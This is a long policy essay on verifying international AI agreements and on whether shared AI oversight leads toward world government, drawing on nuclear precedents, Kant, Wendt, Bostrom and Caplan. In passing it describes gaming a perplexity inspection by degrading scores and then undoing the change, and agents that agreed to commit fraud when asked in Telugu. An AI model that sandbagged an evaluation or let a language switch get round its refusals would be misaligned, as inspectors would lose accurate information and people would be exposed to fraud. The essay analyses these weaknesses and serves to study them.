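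Hiding a large project means keeping hundreds of engineers quiet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and other checks that rely on staff. The other layers use security features in the chips or separate devices attached to them. The researchers find that states could eventually combine these largely independent layers, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. However, much of the equipment either doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested against attack. Whistleblowers are available now, but they are less likely to come forward in a country that jails them.

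The easiest cheating to detect is a huge new training run on ordinary chips in a known place. Verification methods would work less well against stolen weights, improvements to an existing model, or a discovery that lets a developer do the same work with far fewer chips.

### What should the limit measure?

The number of operations is easy to define but only indirectly indicates what a model can do. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

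OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gave the right word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. One that always gave it a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. (Models actually predict pieces of words, and different models cut words up differently, so testers would need to adjust for that.)

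Measuring how well a model predicts text has some advantages for an inspector. The test takes little compute, produces a single number and works on any text, including secret text written the day before. Companies already track this measure because models learn to predict text in the first and usually longest stage of training.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

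Kaplan's objections are convincing if perplexity is the only limit. A company could make its score worse on purpose by having the model spread its guesses more widely, then undo the change after the inspection. But any measure used alone has some fault like this. An agreement could use several, such as perplexity, computing power and tests of particular dangerous skills, and require safeguards as soon as a model crossed the limit on any one of them. This would make cheating harder but cause more false alarms.

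A deal between companies would also need an outside party to oversee it. OpenAI and Anthropic can't inspect each other without exposing secrets, and competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their products. A government agency wouldn't eliminate either problem, but it could at least keep the companies' secrets and would have legal authority to impose the limit.

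### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Politicians often cite nuclear regulation as an example. A week before the Security Council met, a candidate to lead the UN called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

The IAEA's record is better than many people assume. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain much of this, but inspections also let countries give up the bomb without having to trust their neighbours to do the same. When South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA inspectors could check its account of its nuclear material.

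The inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which they discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Part of it was at a site they had visited regularly, but they had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. States can choose whether to accept it. An AI agency that visited only declared data centres could miss secret work, as the inspectors did in Iraq.

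North Korea is the more worrying case because inspectors found signs of cheating and the country still built a bomb. It joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples showed it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it had left the treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

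The agency raised the alarm more than 13 years before the test. Other governments had time to act but never found an effective response that was less dangerous than the problem. An AI agency might give governments only weeks of warning.

AI also differs from nuclear material in ways that make an inspector's work harder:

- Plutonium is a physical substance, and a thief who takes some leaves less behind. Anyone can copy a model's weights without removing the original.
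- The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and physics keeps that figure fairly stable. Researchers at Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could do as much with 10²⁴ operations after two years as with 8 × 10²⁴ at the start.
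- Few businesses need plutonium, but hospitals, banks and film studios all have good reasons to use AI chips.

Chips resemble nuclear material more closely than models do. They are physical and hard to make, and inspectors can count them. An agency would probably do better to build its system around chips while they remain a bottleneck, and to expect to revise its thresholds often.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognizes choose which of their own sites to offer for inspection. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, it would inspect Kenya thoroughly and the United States and China hardly at all, although those two countries produce nearly all of the most capable models.

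Arms control between the United States and Russia may therefore be a better precedent. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, so neither had to trust the other or a third party. But inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### States that fear inspectors, and states that fear exclusion

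The American objection is mostly about sovereignty, but it is also practical. A data centre that trains Heron may also do work for the armed forces. An inspector able to confirm how a company trained its model could learn enough to help a rival copy it, and American and Chinese officials would each assume that some of the inspectors worked for the other country's intelligence services.

Monitoring devices could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a training run stayed within the limit. But both sides would have to trust the device, so they would probably need to build it together or take apart random samples. Baker and colleagues warn that these systems need protection against abuse, since equipment that can monitor or restrict the world's AI chips would give great power to anyone who controlled it.

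Countries with few chips have little for inspectors to find, but they worry that they could lose access to technology if an agency limited who may buy chips or build models. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. An AI treaty that preserved the current ranking of countries would draw the same complaint. Fu's warning about cliques appeals to this fear, and the signatories of the September call seem to have anticipated it, because they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access.

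An agency could offer a bargain like the nuclear one, in which countries that accept inspection get reliable access to computing power and models. This would cost the leading countries money but give others a reason to stay in. The bargain would be credible only if the US government couldn't cancel it in an afternoon, as it could with Claude Fable 5.

### Too weak, or too slow?

Other critics think these proposals ask for too little. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, welcomed the September calls but wanted countries to act at once. His *Statement* (2026) asks each country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that don't comply from its market. More than 60 organisations and experts have gone further and asked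 for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed in November, lacked enforcement powers (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Aguirre is right that a country can act without waiting for an international agency. The EU, for example, can already withdraw a dangerous model from its market. But a national ban doesn't protect against a model that escapes from a laboratory abroad. And without verification, a government that halted its own companies would have to guess whether its rivals had stopped.

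The delay in creating such an agency is a harder objection to answer. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded about three and a half years later, in July 1957. Its inspections of whole countries began only in the 1970s. AI agents are improving so quickly that an agency opened in mid-2030 might be inspecting something quite different from what its founders had in mind.

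Governments could set up verification sooner by doing the slow technical work before they agree on a limit. Chip registers, tamper-proof monitoring devices and trained inspectors all take years to prepare, and would be useful under almost any of the proposed designs. Two countries could also try the methods on each other first, at one data centre each. British and Norwegian AI bodies will share testing practice under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, but the statement "does not create rights or obligations" and doesn't mention inspections. A trial between friendly countries would reveal many of the technical faults, but only a trial that included the United States and China could show whether either would admit the other's inspectors.

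## How far each arrangement is from a world government

None of the AI arrangements that governments have jointly set up can make a state do something it refuses to do, but some proposed ones could. The table lists answers to the five questions from the opening section for each arrangement. It includes the European Union and the UN Security Council for comparison, because both can bind members that object.

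| Arrangement | What members share | Who decides | Binds a member that disagrees? | After a breach | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Test methods, some findings | Members, by consensus or by opting in | No | Nothing formal | Free; loses the others' methods and findings |
| Joint tests | Tasks, translations, results | The institutes that lead each test | No | Nothing formal | Free; loses a say in the test |
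| Shared protocol | Advice on testing | Members, by consensus | No | Scores that others can't compare | Free; same loss |
| Scientific panels | Evidence | The scientists | No | No rules to break | A government can ignore the findings |
| Paris Declaration | Promises on testing, incidents and whistleblowers | Each signatory for itself | No | Criticism | Free; loses some trust |
| US-China channel | Warnings of incidents | Both governments | No | Loss of trust | Free; loses the warnings |
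| Inspectorate (proposed) | Access to large projects | A board, by majority, if it copies the IAEA | Yes | Report to the Security Council | Possible with notice; loses chips or other benefits |
| Joint laboratory (proposed) | Researchers, computing power | One vote per member, if it copies CERN | Only on the laboratory's own affairs | Exclusion | Possible; loses access |
| Treaty with caps (proposed) | Records of chips and training runs | A coalition led by the US and China | Yes, and non-members too | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Gives no protection from force |
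| European Union | Laws, a market, a budget | Often a weighted majority | Yes | Fines, withheld money | Possible; loses free access to the market |
| UN Security Council | Decisions on peace and security | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Yes, except the five permanent members | Sanctions, or force by member states | The UN Charter has no exit clause |

### Where authority changes in kind

The six existing AI arrangements differ a lot in what governments share, but a government can stop taking part in any of them. The United States skipped the third joint test and faced no penalty.

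An international body has a different kind of authority once it can bind or punish a state that objects. A government that dislikes a decision can then no longer ignore it, and has to obey, face a penalty or leave. An inspectorate would have this authority, since its board could find a member in breach by majority vote. A joint laboratory mostly wouldn't, because its votes would decide only what the laboratory itself does.

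An inspectorate would be a long way from a world government, because its members would have agreed to the inspections in advance and could withdraw, as North Korea did. The treaty with caps would come close, on paper, to a world government for a single subject, because its members could use force against a state that had never joined. But the United States and China would lead the coalition and neither could safely attack the other, so in practice the treaty would look more like two great powers governing everyone else.

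The UN Security Council already works somewhat like a world government. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council banned trade with Iraq and authorised other states to use force, and a coalition drove the Iraqi army out. In 2001 it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, which is close to passing a law for the world. But it has no army of its own, and each of its five permanent members can veto any action against itself. On matters of war and peace, it is therefore much like a world government for a small state that no permanent member protects, but not for the permanent members.

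The EU can enforce its decisions without an army. In June 2024 its court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million for breaking asylum rules, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply. Hungary didn't pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. An AI agency that handed out chips or computing power could similarly punish members by withholding them.

### Kant's league of states

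The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides objections to world government into those that say it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Kant had worries of the first two kinds.

*Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 1795) compares states without a common law to people without a government. Each state judges its own case, and a peace treaty ends one war but leaves states free to find a reason for the next. Kant wanted states to form a league that would end all wars and protect each member's freedom but have no power to rule them. The league could start with one powerful republic and grow as others joined.

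Kant had two arguments against merging the states into one. First, a state consists of a lawgiver and people who obey, so many nations inside one state would become a single nation, but his aim was to secure the rights of separate nations. Second, people living without laws may force each other to accept a government, but Kant thought that states could no longer rightly be forced in this way because they already have laws of their own.

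Kant also feared that a universal monarchy would turn into a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy, because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows.

But in the same essay, Kant also wrote that reason requires states to accept public laws backed by force and form a state of nations that would grow to include everyone. He thought states rejected this in practice although it was correct in theory, so he settled for the league as a "negative surrogate" for a world republic. He admitted that war could always break out again under the league.

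The best reply to Kant builds on that admission. If people need a common power to be safe from each other, it is hard to see why states don't. A league that any member can defy may fail just when the others need it. Kant's point about distance is also weaker now that orders cross the world in a second, though his fear of despotism is more convincing, because fast communications help a despot too.

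### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks Kant's account stops one stage too early, before a world state. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) defines a world state as an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Before one could exist, states would have to stop seeing each other as military threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common authority's binding decisions on the use of force.

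Such a state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and even let them keep their armies, as long as it could command a joint response. It wouldn't need a president. Wendt thinks a "completed" EU covering the whole world would qualify.

The argument relies on two pressures, one of which comes from weapons. States that can't trust each other keep developing better arms, so war becomes more destructive and it makes sense to organise security on a larger scale. This pressure isn't enough by itself, because nuclear powers can deter each other and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their independence.

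The other pressure is what Wendt, following Hegel, calls the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as equals with rights, and they resist those who don't. A conqueror who ruled the world without recognising the conquered would eventually face revolts and lose the empire.

Wendt describes five stages. At first, states recognise no rights in each other. Then they accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. Next they settle their disputes peacefully, and after that they promise to defend each other. The last stage is a world state.

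Wendt acknowledges that the final step is the hardest to justify, because states that defend each other already seem to have what they need. But each state can still leave, rearm and attack, so its neighbours' safety depends on its goodwill. Wendt argues that people won't be satisfied forever with rights that others can take back. The great powers have the least to gain from giving up the freedom to leave, rearm and attack, but he expects them to do so once small states and armed groups have weapons that can seriously threaten them.

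As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 when he wrote. The number of states rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up, but Wendt counts this as progress too, because peoples will join a larger union willingly only after others have recognised them.

This makes the theory hard to test, because any union of states counts as evidence for it and any breakup counts as preparation for a later union. Wendt suggests looking at the histories of existing states and running computer simulations, but admits that neither may be decisive. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005), Vaughn Shannon replies that a world state is possible but not inevitable, because people make their own choices and history can go backwards. This seems right. War also becomes steadily more destructive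 in Wendt's own account, so civilisation might not last long enough to reach the final stage.

If a world state were coming, governments would have a practical reason to join in early. Wendt advises them to get the best deal they can while the rules are still negotiable.

### Singletons and dangerous inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, "singleton", that covers what Wendt predicts. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

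A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons. A singleton could also be something other than a government, such as a superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on each other.

Any singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but a bad one would be dangerous because people would have no alternative to it. When a country is badly run, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this is possible if the whole world has the same ruler.

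Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from hunting bands to cities, nations and international bodies, and to the possibility that one group will get a decisive lead in AI or another technology. Better surveillance would also help a singleton form, while encryption might make it harder. But the trend towards larger units is fairly weak evidence that a single one will eventually form, and Wendt relies on the same evidence.

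*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes a later argument that doesn't depend on any trend. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons were grey because they need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The method would not stay secret for long, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, most cities would soon be gone.

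The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things;
- the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems;
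- people and governments have very varied motives, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

The remedy depends on the danger. If individuals can easily destroy cities, each state has to be able to stop them before they act. If governments have a strong reason to strike first, something has to restrain the governments themselves, because policing at home won't help. Both are needed in some cases, such as when one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. A single country that refused to monitor its citizens would then endanger everybody, and Bostrom thinks other countries would have good grounds to complain.

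Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings, and officers step in if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on this, though readers often take it as a recommendation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also recognises that such surveillance could protect tyrants. He argues that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of stronger policing and global governance, and that neither can be built quickly once the danger is obvious.

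Critics dispute several of the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that good vaccines or protective equipment might be enough against an engineered disease.

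These replies make the hypothesis less likely, but even a modest chance of losing civilisation would justify a lot of precaution. The more serious problem is that the remedy could itself be a catastrophe. Lerner (2017) argues in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* that people who propose global governance as an answer to existential threats overstate its benefits and understate its drawbacks.

### Caplan on totalitarianism that lasts

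The economist Bryan Caplan makes the case about harms most forcefully, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan asks whether it was luck that the main ones didn't last long.

Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died, because the new leaders were unwilling to go on as before. Caplan thinks they lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from these comparisons, as Albania did, but it would also miss new ideas and fall behind its rivals.

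A totalitarian world state could stagnate for centuries without danger to itself, because its officials would see no better country elsewhere and no rival could overtake it. New technology might also help it survive, for example if brain scans could expose doubters in the ruling party or medicine could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. He admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, but they allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's argument. If lasting totalitarianism and the destruction of civilisation were equally bad, a single world government would have to cut the chance of destruction by about 25 percentage points to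 be worth the risk.

In a good reply recorded in one of the chapter's footnotes, Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, since someone might otherwise use a new technology to conquer the world. Caplan answered that any world government would start out democratic and that the trouble would come later. He also thought no country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the rest.

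The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by the policies of a world government couldn't "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. It also argues that the world's problems can be solved without one.

These arguments are about a world with only one government, whereas an AI inspectorate would leave nearly 200 countries in place, each with its own police, taxes and borders. People could still compare countries and emigrate. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether we would rather lose sovereignty over our freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over our lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking because he doubts that the inspectors' powers would stay so limited.

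### Does sharing grow into central rule?

Caplan suggests two paths to world government. Trading blocs could become political unions and then merge. Or an agency with a narrow task, such as protecting the environment, could end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because the environment affects almost everything in an economy. AI may soon affect just as much of the economy.

Europe is his main example. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and West German coal and steel under a common authority. Six countries set up the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952. Five years later they agreed to form a wider economic community. Its successor, the EU, now has 27 members, most of which share a currency.

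However, the Coal and Steel Community went beyond sharing information from the start. Its High Authority could make binding decisions and fine companies, and the Community had a court. Schuman openly called it a first step towards a European federation.

Even then, member states could slow or block European integration. The French parliament blocked a plan for a European army in 1954. In 1965 France began a boycott of the European Economic Community's meetings that lasted about seven months, partly to stop a move to majority voting. In practice, members kept a veto on important matters for years after that. Each major transfer of power needed a new treaty that every member had to ratify.

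In civil aviation, by contrast, Australia and New Zealand proposed in 1944 that an international body should own and run the main air routes. Other governments refused, and ICAO has never come close to such a role. It gained some power when its safety audits became compulsory in 1999, but its members can still opt out of its standards more than 80 years after the Chicago Convention.

Weather services have cooperated for even longer. Their directors founded an international organisation in 1873, which became the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), now a UN agency. Countries exchange observations every day because none can forecast tomorrow's weather using only observations from its own territory. Each government still controls its own weather service. WMO members promise to do their utmost to carry out its decisions, but a member that finds a technical requirement impracticable only has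 to explain why.

An international body can also lose power. The World Trade Organization opened in 1995 with an appeals body whose rulings were binding. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges, and from December 2019 there were too few to hear appeals.

These few cases aren't conclusive, but they don't support the idea that sharing alone leads step by step to central rule. The European case shows that a body with binding powers can gain more, especially if its founders want it to and its members are neighbours with similar governments. The Network has no binding powers, and its most powerful member is openly hostile to global governance.

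A sudden shock seems more likely than gradual cooperation to create a central authority. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came directly out of world wars. The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after it missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A disaster caused by AI might likewise move governments closer to a world agency in a month than decades of joint testing would.

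People who oppose such an agency still have some reason to watch the Network, because its trained testers and agreed methods would make an inspectorate easier to set up after a shock. But governments would have to decide to create one, and they could give it an end date. The treaty behind the Coal and Steel Community had a fifty-year limit and expired in 2002, although the wider European institutions had taken over its work long before then.

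### Does sharing give false comfort?

The opposite worry is that arrangements without enforcement do too little, and that governments relax because they seem to be doing something.

The best historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba, in their chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, explain that this weakness allowed the Soviet Union to continue a sophisticated weapons programme long after it had signed. Negotiators began work on inspections in 1991, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001, arguing that the measures wouldn't detect cheating and would put national security and business secrets at risk. American officials could raise the same objections to AI inspections.

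The treaty may still have discouraged other countries from starting their own programmes, and Bostrom mentions strengthening it among several limited steps people could take against dangerous inventions. A weak agreement does harm only if governments drop other precautions because of it.

A made-up example shows how this could happen with AI tests. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a country's own safeguards prevent harm from 70% of the dangerous ones. Then 3% of new models will cause harm. Suppose the country then joins a shared test that catches 60% of dangerous models before release. If it keeps its own safeguards, and the two work independently, the figure falls to 1.2%. If it decides the shared test is enough and drops its own safeguards, the figure rises to 4%, which is higher than the 3% it had without the shared test.

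Governments have shown little sign so far of relaxing in this way. The EU gained its powers over frontier models while it belonged to the Network, and Britain gave its institute more money. The joint tests have also mostly found problems, such as agents that refused to commit fraud in English but agreed to in Telugu, so the results are no reasonable assurance of safety.

The Paris Declaration is more open to the objection because it contains promises. A minister can point to a signed commitment on early warning, even though it sets no deadline and names no office to call. Bostrom similarly warns that partial measures in general cover only some of the dangers and may work only for a time, though he thinks it may be prudent to start with them.

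### Power without a government

A state can also lose control over its own affairs without joining anything. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened sanctions against foreign companies that did business there. The EU forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it needed access to American banks. No treaty had given the United States authority over Total, and France had no vote on the sanctions.

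AI also gives some governments power over people and companies abroad. American export rules cover some chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need permission from Washington to sell to a customer in China. The US government can also cut off access to models, as it did for foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. China has comparable power over rare earths. After it restricted exports of some of them in 2025, several foreign car factories had to stop work temporarily.

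The supplier decides alone. A country that disagrees may have to comply or risk losing its chips or models. It can escape only by finding another supplier or building its own industry, which may take many years. This gives the supplier more control than the Network or the Paris Declaration has over anyone.

US control over other countries' access to chips and AI models isn't a world government. Wendt's definition requires people to accept an authority as rightful, and few countries think that Washington has a right to decide which models they may use. Its power also lasts only as long as other countries depend on US supply. Buyers can smuggle chips or switch to Chinese open-weight models, and they have more reason to do so each time Washington cuts off access.

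But informal power could grow much stronger. Bostrom observes that a single superpower could in theory provide the global governance that a vulnerable world needs, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. If no other country could ever challenge that superpower, it would be a singleton, even if every country kept its own parliament and its seat at the UN.

An international agency might give a country such as Kenya more independence. Kenya would have to admit inspectors, but it would get a vote on the rules.
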